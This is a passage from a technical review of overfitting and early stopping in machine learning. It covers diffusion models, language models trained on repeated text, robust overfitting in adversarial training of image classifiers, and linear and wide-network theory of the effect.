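The high error late in training depends on an unusual test set. Each test input reuses the noise from a training example, with some fresh noise added, to imitate misleading features that recur in real data. Some test inputs therefore contain noise that the network has learned to associate with a wrong label. The proof would not apply if the noise were entirely fresh. Han and colleagues also trained a deeper network on real photographs with 20% of the labels flipped. Its test accuracy was consistently lower than with correct labels, which shows that the flipped labels reduced accuracy but doesn't show that the later epochs did.

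### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, developers add noise to real images, and a network learns to estimate the correction that removes it. This resembles ordinary regression, with the noisy image as the input and the correction as the target. However, *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) showed that fitting the training data closely is far more damaging in diffusion models than in ordinary regression.

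A classifier's training loss depends only on its outputs for the training images, so two networks can both fit those images perfectly and still classify new images differently. A diffusion model's training loss averages over every possible noisy version of each training image, so a perfect fit determines the network's output for almost every input. When a model with this perfect fit removes noise to generate an image, it ends up reproducing a training image.

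Training and test loss can both be small only if the training images, with a little noise added, already resemble the whole distribution of images. The number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension $d'$, roughly the number of independent ways in which images can vary. If $\sigma$ is the lowest noise level in training and each image consists of $d$ values, one version of the bound is

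$$n \ge \left(8\sigma\sqrt{d}\right)^{-d'/2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With a noise level of $\sigma = 0.001$, the formula requires at least 3,400 images if $d' = 20$ and about 12 million if $d' = 40$. The formula gives no useful limit when $\sigma$ is above about 0.002.

Farghly and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. The smallest produced poor images, medium-sized ones produced good new images, and the largest reproduced training images. Test error was U-shaped in model size, with no second descent. Large diffusion models still work well in practice, and Farghly and colleagues identify early stopping during training as one of the reasons they don't overfit in this way. In work on diffusion models, "early stopping" can also mean ending the noise removal slightly before the last step when generating an image, which is unrelated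 to choosing a checkpoint.

### Language models that repeat their training text

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a very large collection of text. Most training plans are based on a single pass through that text, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it. Repeating text becomes more attractive as new text runs short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation used for this training grows fourfold.

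They trained models repeatedly on 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, validation loss fell at first and rose after too many epochs. A 2023 formula for training on repeated data had predicted that more epochs would never raise the loss, but its creators had left out most of the runs that overfitted. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size:

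| Weights in the model | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best number of epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The two largest models needed 32 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew, whereas with the usual decay the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million weights. This agrees with theory for linear regression, in which the right amount of regularisation removes double descent in model size. Training length still mattered, and even with the best decay, training for more than 8 or 16 epochs did not help.

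Choosing the number of epochs this way takes more compute than ordinary early stopping, because Kim and colleagues trained a separate model, with its own learning-rate schedule, for each number of epochs.

The best training length also depends on how the model will be used. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of several models with 300 million weights each, and three of them together beat the estimated best performance of a single model of any size. Large groups worked best when each model was trained for more epochs, and with less weight decay, than would be best for that model alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitted models may learn different things from the same text.

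Other forms of regularisation can move the best stopping point much later. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens and also tuned the batch size. These are the results for 1.5 billion weights:

| Training method | Best number of epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 512 sequences per batch | 8 | 3.124 |
| 64 sequences per batch | 20 | 2.977 |
| 64 per batch, with three further changes | 32 | 2.946 |

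The further changes were regrouping the documents into new sequences at every epoch, using the same weights to represent input and output tokens, and applying weight decay to those weights. For a model with 153 million weights, the best number of epochs rose from 40 to 112 with smaller batches and to 240 with all the changes. Smaller batches probably help because their gradients are noisier, which makes it harder to fit the details of the training text. They also reduced the need for strong weight decay. With 64 sequences per batch, the weight decay that was best for a single epoch remained best for the longest useful runs. The benefit has a limit, since models trained with batches of 16 overfitted more.

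Strong weight decay can be worse than the usual amount in short runs. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 in single-epoch training at every compute budget. When training could repeat a set of 250 million tokens, 1.0 gave a lower loss only above about $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, where the best runs used more epochs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that the best weight decay rises with repetition, reaching 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters.

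Very large models may never train long enough to overfit. By Min's extrapolation, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years to reach its best stopping point, so a deadline would end the run first.

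## Adversarial training: robust accuracy peaks and then falls

Large image classifiers trained on ordinary, mostly correct labels can usually train to the end without much rise in test error. When similar networks train on attacked images, their error on attacked test images, called robust test error, can rise substantially before training ends. Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with its ordinary labels, using ten-step PGD attacks with a limit of 8/255. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and cut it by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut. It then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five of the 200 epochs, even though robust training error kept falling.

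Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Someone choosing a checkpoint by clean error would therefore have kept a late one and lost most of the available robustness.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows how robust error can rise without a similar rise in clean error. It examines test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of them correctly, but its accuracy on them dropped steeply as the perturbation grew. The boundary between classes had moved close enough to these images for a small perturbation to cross it. The high accuracy without an attack is partly expected, because images that were once classified correctly under attack were probably easy to begin with.

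### Four datasets and two kinds of limit

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The figures below are test errors in per cent, and the clean errors come from the same checkpoints as the robust ones.

| Dataset | Limit | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, final |
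|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
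| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, probably 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

The ImageNet rows show by far the largest rises, but they are the least reliable. Rice and colleagues took two robust models that another group had released and continued training them at a learning rate of 0.001. They had no training log for the $\ell_\infty$ model, so they did not know how long it had already been trained. Its robust error was 66.4% when they started and fell to 62.7% before rising again.

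The $\ell_\infty$ model's robust error on ImageNet also fluctuated, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs, compared with 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The best error is the lowest single value on the curve while the final error is an average, so noise exaggerates the difference between them. Noise alone is still unlikely to explain a rise of 22.8 points. But clean error rose by 13.5 points as well, so these models were getting worse in general, not only under attack.

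The paper gives the $\ell_2$ limit on ImageNet as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places, so its size is uncertain. The most plausible value is 3, because the attack moved in steps of length 0.5, which would overshoot a limit of 76/255 (about 0.3) on the first step.

On the three smaller datasets, robust error rose less under the $\ell_2$ limit than under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. The $\ell_2$ attack was weaker, so this difference does not show that $\ell_2$ training is safer. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length about 1.74, whereas the $\ell_2$ limit was about 0.5. The CIFAR-10 comparison also used a larger network for the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

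### Larger perturbations

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Late in training, robust accuracy fell relatively little at 2/255 and more severely as the limit grew to 8/255. This trend fits the results for ordinary training, which is adversarial training with a limit of zero and usually shows little overfitting.

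Beyond 8/255 the rise in error shrinks again:

| Limit | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise (points) | Share of robust accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 68.7 | 71.9 | 3.2 | 10% |

Networks trained with larger perturbation limits withstand fewer attacks even at their best, so they have less robust accuracy to lose. As the last column shows, the drop is a roughly constant share of that best accuracy. This suggests a simpler explanation for the smaller rise than that of Wei and colleagues, who take it as a sign that very large perturbations reduce robust overfitting.

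### The learning-rate drop

On CIFAR-10 the best checkpoint comes just after the first cut in the learning rate, so the sudden cut might be causing the overfitting. Rice and colleagues tested this by training an 18-layer residual network with four smoother schedules. One lowered the rate in ten small steps over 500 epochs, and another lowered it linearly between epochs 100 and 150. A third followed a cosine curve down to zero, and the fourth was cyclic, rising from zero to 0.2 and then falling back to zero.

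Robust error still rose late in training under most of these schedules, but more gradually. With the cyclic schedule, the best checkpoint came near the end, but stretching that schedule from 200 to 300 epochs made both the best and the final error worse. None of the four schedules matched the lowest error reached by the schedule with sudden cuts. Smoothing the schedule therefore removed the sharp dip in error but not the overfitting.

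They then varied the sudden cut itself:

| First learning rate | Epoch of the cut | Second learning rate | Best robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 46.7 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.01 | 47.4 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.01 | 46.9 |
| 0.06 | 100 | 0.01 | 47.4 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 51.0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.05 | 49.3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.006 | 46.0 |

The size of the learning rate cut matters, but its timing makes little difference. Halving the rate instead of dividing it by ten raises the error rate by 2.6 points. Differences of less than a point mean little, because an error rate measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point.

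Overfitting may depend on a low learning rate, whether or not a cut precedes it. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust error began to rise before any cut. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, it was already rising after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that the starting rate was already low enough for overfitting to begin.

This makes the choice between halting a run and selecting a checkpoint afterwards more important. On CIFAR-10, a patience rule that halted training before epoch 100 would miss the lowest robust error, because the network reaches it only after the learning-rate cut. A user can instead shorten the whole schedule. With a single-step attack, which needs less compute, and a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, Rice and colleagues ended at a robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). They didn't need to select a checkpoint,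 but they had to find the right schedule length, because shorter runs underperformed and longer ones overfitted.

### Wider networks

To explain double descent, Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesise that longer training and larger networks both increase effective complexity. If so, they should have similar effects on robust error.

Rice and colleagues adversarially trained 28-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, the largest 20 times as wide as the basic version. As width increased, robust error at the end of training followed a double descent curve, rising for a while and then falling again well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images. The lowest robust error reached during training also kept falling with width. At every width, however, training for longer eventually made robust error worse.

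| Width factor | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 48.8 |

Doubling the width lowered the final error by 2.6 points, while choosing the best checkpoint of the narrower network lowered it by 8.2. Even the much smaller 18-layer network had a lower error at its best checkpoint (46.7%) than the widest network had at the end of training. So in adversarial training, extra width and extra epochs are not interchangeable, and the hypothesis does not explain robust overfitting. The error could still fall a second time after far more than 200 epochs, but there is no sign of this in these runs.

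### How stopping changed the ranking of methods

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed many improvements to PGD training. One of the most successful was TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It trains on the loss for the clean image plus a penalty when an attack changes the network's output:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x), f(x+\delta))$$

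Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, and a larger $\beta$ favours robustness over clean accuracy. Under a 20-round attack on CIFAR-10, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ had a robust error of 43.4% and the model from Mądry and colleagues had 53.0%, so TRADES appeared almost ten points better than plain PGD training.

However, the TRADES result came from an early checkpoint. The paper describes a run of 100 epochs, but its released code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that cut was the best of the run. On the longer schedule used by Mądry and colleagues, TRADES reached a robust error of 44.1%, which then rose to 50.6%.

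Rice and colleagues then evaluated plain PGD training at its best checkpoint too, and its robust error under the 20-round attack was 42.3%, slightly lower than that of TRADES. Both methods have a robust error of about 42 to 44% at their best checkpoints and about 51% at the end of training. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from comparing an early TRADES checkpoint with a late PGD checkpoint.

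A stronger, independent test supports this. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Under AutoAttack, robust error was 46.6% for the early-stopped PGD model, 46.9% for TRADES and 56.0% for the model from Mądry and colleagues. Only three of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested with a limit of 8/255 were more robust than the early-stopped one, and at least two of those three had used extra training data.

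The early-stopped model may have had a size advantage, though. Its previously reported error of 42% matches that of the network with a width factor of 20, which is wider than the one used for TRADES. The earlier figures were also optimistic. Under AutoAttack, the early-stopped model's error on CIFAR-100 rises from 71.9% to 81.1%.

The two methods' training runs differed in more than early stopping. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings behind 21 published results on CIFAR-10. Only TRADES and Rice and colleagues had stopped training early, but TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. They also generated attacks differently during training. Pang and colleagues found that these seemingly minor differences could change robust accuracy by about 5 points, far more than the gap between the two methods' best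 checkpoints.

Plain PGD training therefore matched TRADES partly because it had better settings. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with their tuned settings, it achieved the best AutoAttack results then reported. TRADES may well have a real advantage, but it is much smaller than the original ten points.

### Choosing without the test set

The researchers chose the checkpoints with the best errors so far by looking at the test set, which can make those errors look too low. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and tracked robust error on them during training. The checkpoint they chose this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint, so choosing without the test set raised the error by only 0.2 points.

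A validation set of 1,000 images can be enough to choose a checkpoint, even though its standard error is about 1.6 points at this error rate. All the checkpoints are tested on the same images, so much of the chance variation is common to them and does not affect their order. The differences that matter are also large, because robust error rises by several points after its minimum. Attacking 1,000 validation images with ten rounds of PGD adds roughly 2% to the computation of an epoch that already attacks 49,000 training images.

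This was one network on one dataset, and selecting a checkpoint would be harder on curves as noisy as ImageNet's. Rice and colleagues still urged others to use validation sets and examine the whole learning curve.

Some later work reports results for both the checkpoint chosen on validation data and the last one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does so for BETA-AT, a method that changes how training and attack are formulated. BETA-AT is significantly more robust than the older methods at the last checkpoint, but performs about the same when all of them use early stopping. Its benefit is that the user does not need to choose a checkpoint. A reader who saw only the final errors would mistake this benefit for a more robust model.

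### Overfitting to a weak attack

Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with another failure, which happens when the training attack is too weak. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the many small moves of PGD with one large one:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

An update then needs only two gradient computations. For years researchers thought that networks trained this way could not resist stronger attacks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that they could if each attack started from a random perturbation and the step was not too large. Otherwise, training often ended in what the paper called catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust network lost all its accuracy against PGD within a couple of epochs.

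The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The single-step runs lasted 30 epochs unless stopped early, and the PGD run lasted 40.

| Training attack | Clean error (%) | Robust error under PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step 8/255 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 28.9 | 61.1 | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 16.2 | 53.9 | 12.2 |
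| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 14.0 | 100.0 | 12.1 |
| The same, stopped early | 29.1 | 59.6 | 8.8 |
| PGD, seven rounds | 17.5 | 49.3 | 68.8 |

Stopping early saves a collapsing run, but the resulting network performs poorly even on clean images, probably because the collapse came about two-thirds of the way through training, when the learning rate was still high. Choosing a better step size and starting point avoids the collapse and gives a better network.

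Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the attacks. A single full step from zero changes nearly every pixel value by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so the network can learn to resist only those perturbations. When they attacked collapsed networks with PGD, the successful perturbations tended to lie further inside the limit. *SORA* (2026), which proposes adjusting the step size during training, also supports this explanation. In its tests, collapsed networks' accuracy against FGSM peaked at a particular perturbation size, which was larger when the networks were trained with a larger $\epsilon$.

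In one run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came around epoch 13. Test accuracy under PGD suddenly fell, while training and test accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose. The network's resistance to FGSM carried over to new images, so it had overfitted to the attack rather than memorised its training images.

Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting need different checks. A stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting on the training images, so Wong and colleagues could detect it by running five rounds of PGD on one training batch after each epoch. Robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images.

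Larger perturbations make collapse more likely. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with FGSM on Caltech256, an image dataset, was stable for perturbation limits below 12 (on the scale from 0 to 255). At 12 the network began to collapse, although its best checkpoint was still within about 3 points of PGD training. The gap widened from 16 upwards.

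Weakening the attack can also do harm without causing a collapse. Some researchers use "early stopping" to mean cutting short the attack on each training image, rather than choosing an earlier checkpoint. When Pang and colleagues tested one such method, it lowered clean error from 17.5% to 13.5% in one setting. Robust error rose by 0.9 points under ten rounds of PGD and by 1.9 points under AutoAttack, so about half of the loss of robustness did not show up under PGD.

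Avoiding collapse does not prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 200 epochs, a step size of 10/255 eventually led to collapse, although it had worked in shorter runs. With a step size of 7/255, the network never collapsed, but its robust error under PGD still rose gradually from 53.7% to 59.8%. Since the same gradual rise occurs with ten-step PGD training, a weak training attack cannot be its main cause.

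## Robust overfitting without noise: a linear model

Fitting noise can raise ordinary test error late in training, and it can also reduce robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that networks trained to convergence with some wrong labels are more vulnerable to attack. But robust error also rises steeply on CIFAR-10, where the labels are mostly correct. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved that fitting the training data exactly in a linear model can make predictions less robust even when every target is correct.

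### Two kinds of error

Each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is exactly $\theta^\star \cdot x$, where the true coefficient vector $\theta^\star$ has norm 1. There are fewer training examples than dimensions ($n < d$), so many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator.

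At test time an attacker may add any perturbation that is perpendicular to $\theta^\star$ and has $\ell_2$ length at most $\epsilon$. Such a perturbation leaves the true answer unchanged, just as a small attack on a photograph of a cat doesn't change which animal it shows. Donhauser and colleagues call these perturbations consistent. The robust risk is the expected squared error under the worst consistent perturbation.

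The estimated coefficients have a part along $\theta^\star$ and a part orthogonal to it. Let $A$ be the squared error of the first part and $B$ the squared length of the second, which should be zero. The clean risk is $A + B$, because inputs vary equally in all directions. The attacker can exploit only the orthogonal part, and can use it to shift any prediction by up to $\epsilon\sqrt{B}$ in whichever direction increases the error. An error of size $r$ therefore becomes $r + \epsilon\sqrt{B}$. Squaring this and averaging over Gaussian inputs gives the robust risk:

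$$A + (1+\epsilon^2)B + \sqrt{\frac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}B(A+B)}$$

Both kinds of error count equally without an attack, but $B$ counts for more under attack, so it can be worth accepting a larger $A$ to reduce $B$.

### A worked example

Suppose there are twice as many dimensions as examples and $\epsilon = 0.4$. With 1,000 examples, a typical input has length 45, so the perturbation is tiny.

The interpolator recovers only the part of $\theta^\star$ that lies in directions covered by the training inputs. These make up half of all directions, so the recovered part has squared length 0.5. Its component along $\theta^\star$ is also 0.5, which gives $A = (1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$ and $B = 0.5 - 0.5^2 = 0.25$. The part orthogonal to $\theta^\star$ comes from having too few examples to determine the true direction, not from noise.

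Multiplying every coefficient by 0.8 shrinks them uniformly, which is a simple stand-in for ridge regression or early stopping. The last two rows of the table give the best results for the actual methods, calculated in the limit of many dimensions and examples.

| Model | $A$ | $B$ | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.766 |
| Shrunk to 80% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.730 |
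| Best ridge penalty, about 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.746 |
| Best stopping time, $t \approx 4$ | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.761 |

Shrinking the interpolator raises its clean risk slightly but lowers its robust risk from about 0.77 to 0.73. Slight shrinkage barely raises the clean risk. For example, shrinking by 1% lowers $B$ by 0.005 but raises the clean risk by only 0.00005. In this model, some shrinkage therefore helps against any attack, however weak. The gain disappears as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, which fits the milder robust overfitting that Wei and colleagues found with small perturbation limits.

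Ridge regression and early stopping reduce the robust risk less than uniform shrinkage does because they shrink weak directions more than strong ones. For a given $A$, this uneven shrinkage leaves a larger $B$. Early stopping shrinks more unevenly than ridge, and here it lowers the robust risk by less than 1%.

Donhauser and colleagues proved their result for ridge and inferred the benefit of stopping from its similarity to ridge, leaving a formal proof to future work. For this model, a short argument shows that a late enough stop always lowers the robust risk, although perhaps not by much. Late in training, the weights fall short of their final values by a small fraction in each direction the data cover. Stopping there raises the clean risk with the square of that fraction, but lowers $B$ roughly in proportion to the fraction itself.

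The best penalty grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples, and at high ratios the gains become less meaningful. With eight dimensions per example, the interpolator's robust risk is 1.09, worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero. Shrinking the interpolator by the best amount reduces its risk considerably, but the result is still less than 1% better than always predicting zero.

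### When regression is trained on attacks

The regression models above never see an attack during training, so they do not show robust overfitting in the strict sense. Donhauser and colleagues had a reason for this choice. Training on consistent perturbations would require knowing the direction of $\theta^\star$, which would give away the answer. Training on unrestricted $\ell_2$ perturbations changes the loss to

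$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\lvert y_i - \theta\cdot x_i\rvert + \epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert\right)^2$$

This stays above zero even for a model that fits every unperturbed target, and Donhauser and colleagues conclude that such training prevents interpolation.

That conclusion is too strong for small attacks. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that the minimum-norm interpolator minimises this loss when the perturbation limit is below a threshold that depends on the data. Training on weak attacks can therefore end at this interpolator, which shrinkage would improve. Above the threshold, the minimiser no longer fits every target, and for very large attacks it is zero.

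*Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) shows that, for high-dimensional Gaussian inputs, adversarial training behaves like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty whose strength adapts during training. The analysis uses a new example for each update, so the model has no fixed training set to overfit.

*Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) analyses early stopping directly. It assumes unlimited data, so that ordinary gradient descent would eventually recover the true coefficients $\theta^\star$ exactly, and lets the attacker perturb inputs in any direction. The target stays the same even if the perturbation changes the true answer, so $\theta^\star$ is vulnerable and smaller coefficients can be safer. Against $\ell_2$ attacks, the paper proves that the best stopped model has at most 1.69 times the lowest possible robust risk.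 If inputs vary equally in all directions, this model is exactly optimal, because gradient descent then learns every direction at the same rate and stopping early shrinks all coefficients by the same factor.

This guarantee fails for some other attacks. Suppose two inputs have true coefficients 0.1 and 1, and the attacker can change the first 100 times as far as the second. A robust model would ignore the first input, which hardly matters for accuracy, and keep the second. Gradient descent shrinks both coefficients by the same factor at every stopping time, so no checkpoint is close to that model. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that the stopped model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one in such cases, and that rescaling the inputs to suit the attack restores the guarantee. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) likewise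 found that the right kind of regularisation for linear classifiers depends on which perturbations the attacker can use.

### Classifiers trained on attacks

A linear classifier can fit attacked examples more easily than a regression model can, because it only needs to get the sign right. Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression on $\ell_\infty$ attacks limited to 0.1, using 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions. The correct label was the sign of the first input value. Ridge and early stopping both gave lower robust and clean error than training to the end. Weakening the ridge penalty continued to hurt performance well after the classifier had fitted every attacked training example.

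Unrestricted attacks of this size can change the sign of the first value in about 8% of examples, which amounts to adding label noise. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with attacks that did not change the first value. The robust error was similar and ridge still helped, so mislabelled training examples cannot be the cause. Donhauser and colleagues also derived the errors of the ridge and unpenalised classifiers in the limit of many dimensions, and these predictions matched the simulations.

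Their explanation concerns how widely the classifier spreads its weights. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change the classifier's score by at most the attack's per-input limit times the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs it changes. If the classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single irrelevant input, an attack with a limit of 0.1 can change the score by 0.1 through that input. If weights with the same total squared size are spread evenly over 8,000 irrelevant inputs, the same attack can change the score by 8.9.

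Without a penalty, gradient descent eventually approaches the classifier with the largest margin on its worst training example. In many dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier needs weights on many inputs to gain margin on each one. A strong penalty instead favours a large average margin, which a classifier can achieve with fewer inputs. Simulations support this account, but Donhauser and colleagues present it as a conjecture.

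Surprisingly, flipping a moderate share of the training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalised classifier, apparently because the classifier could no longer reach the largest-margin solution. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better, so the result doesn't justify adding wrong labels.

Ridge brought almost no benefit against $\ell_2$ attacks. Their effect depends only on the length of the weight vector, and rescaling the weights does not change a linear classifier's decisions. Robust overfitting in this model therefore depends on the type of attack as well as on having few examples.

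### Cleaned images of digits

Donhauser and colleagues also looked for the effect in neural networks, using MNIST images of the handwritten digits 1 and 3. To remove ambiguous or mislabelled images, they first trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units and discarded every image that any of them took more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images and measured test accuracy under ten-step $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

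Robust accuracy was significantly higher at the best checkpoint than at the end of training. The experiment tested only early stopping, not ridge regularisation. The description mentions attacks only on test images, so the networks probably trained on unaltered ones, as in the regression model. Some noise may also remain after the cleaning, although probably little, because the digits 1 and 3 look so different.

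### Nonlinear networks

The linear formulas rely on knowing the worst attack exactly, which is not possible for a deep network. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, avoided this problem by studying networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in the weights. They also replaced the attacker's size limit with a setting that controls how fast the attack moves. Averaged over random starting weights, the network's prediction after training for time $t$ with squared loss is

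$$f_t(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1}\left(I - e^{-K\,\Xi(t)}\right)y$$

Here $K$ contains the similarities between training examples, and $k(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each training example. In ordinary training, $\Xi(t)$ is $t$ times the identity matrix. In adversarial training, it is a diagonal matrix that gives each example its own training time, which increases faster when the attack on that example is stronger.

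The attacks affect the network only through these differences between examples. If the perturbations are small, the exponential term shrinks to zero as training continues, whatever the individual times. The network then loses the robustness it had gained, even without wrong labels, and ends up identical to one trained without attacks.

Fu and Wang tested a related idea on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, with adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. An infinitely wide network with five convolutional layers had a robust accuracy of 1.7% when trained to convergence. Robust accuracy rose to 23.5% when they used 2,000 of the images to choose a separate training time for each example and class. Early stopping is a cruder form of this method that uses one training time for all examples.

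The theory predicts a much larger loss of robustness than occurs in practice. Rice and colleagues' final network still classified nearly half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas networks with standard training usually withstand almost no attacks of that size. The gap may arise because real runs end long before the limit, but real networks' features also change during training, while the theory assumes they stay fixed.

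Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studied a two-layer convolutional network that does learn features. Each input has one patch that reveals its class, and the other patches contain random noise. The attack can weaken the informative patch until almost nothing is left of it. Training goes through three stages:

1. The network learns the informative feature well enough to classify unaltered inputs.
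2. Learning of that feature nearly stops, because the attack removes most of it from the training examples.
3. The network fits the attacked examples by memorising the noise in each one.

The memorised noise does not help the network classify new inputs. By the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, but robust test error is at least about one half. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network correctly classified every attacked training example and 98.5% of unaltered test inputs, but only 17.5% of attacked test inputs.

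This explains how a network can keep its clean accuracy while fitting attacked training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. It doesn't explain why stopping early helps, because the proof describes the final network and does not show that an earlier one was more robust. Li and Li also show that memorisation can take far fewer extra weights than robustness everywhere. If a network already classifies unaltered inputs well, correcting its answers only close to each training example takes roughly as many extra weights as there are numbers in the training set. A network that is robust everywhere can need exponentially many weights in the worst case.

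*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the gap between robust training and test error for models whose output changes slowly with the input. The bound applies only when the targets are noisy.

Other results show that fitting attacked examples need not ruin robustness. Shi and Liu (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that some large networks fit almost all attacked training examples and still have low robust test error, if the classes are well separated and the attack is not too strong. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that training would find them. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses training and proves that a two-layer network reaches a robust solution on another kind of structured data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision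 Transformers* (2026) finds that a two-layer vision transformer can fit all the attacked examples and remain robust on new ones if the attack is small enough relative to the strength of the informative signal, but that it fails under larger perturbations.

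## Hard examples and mismatched labels in adversarial training

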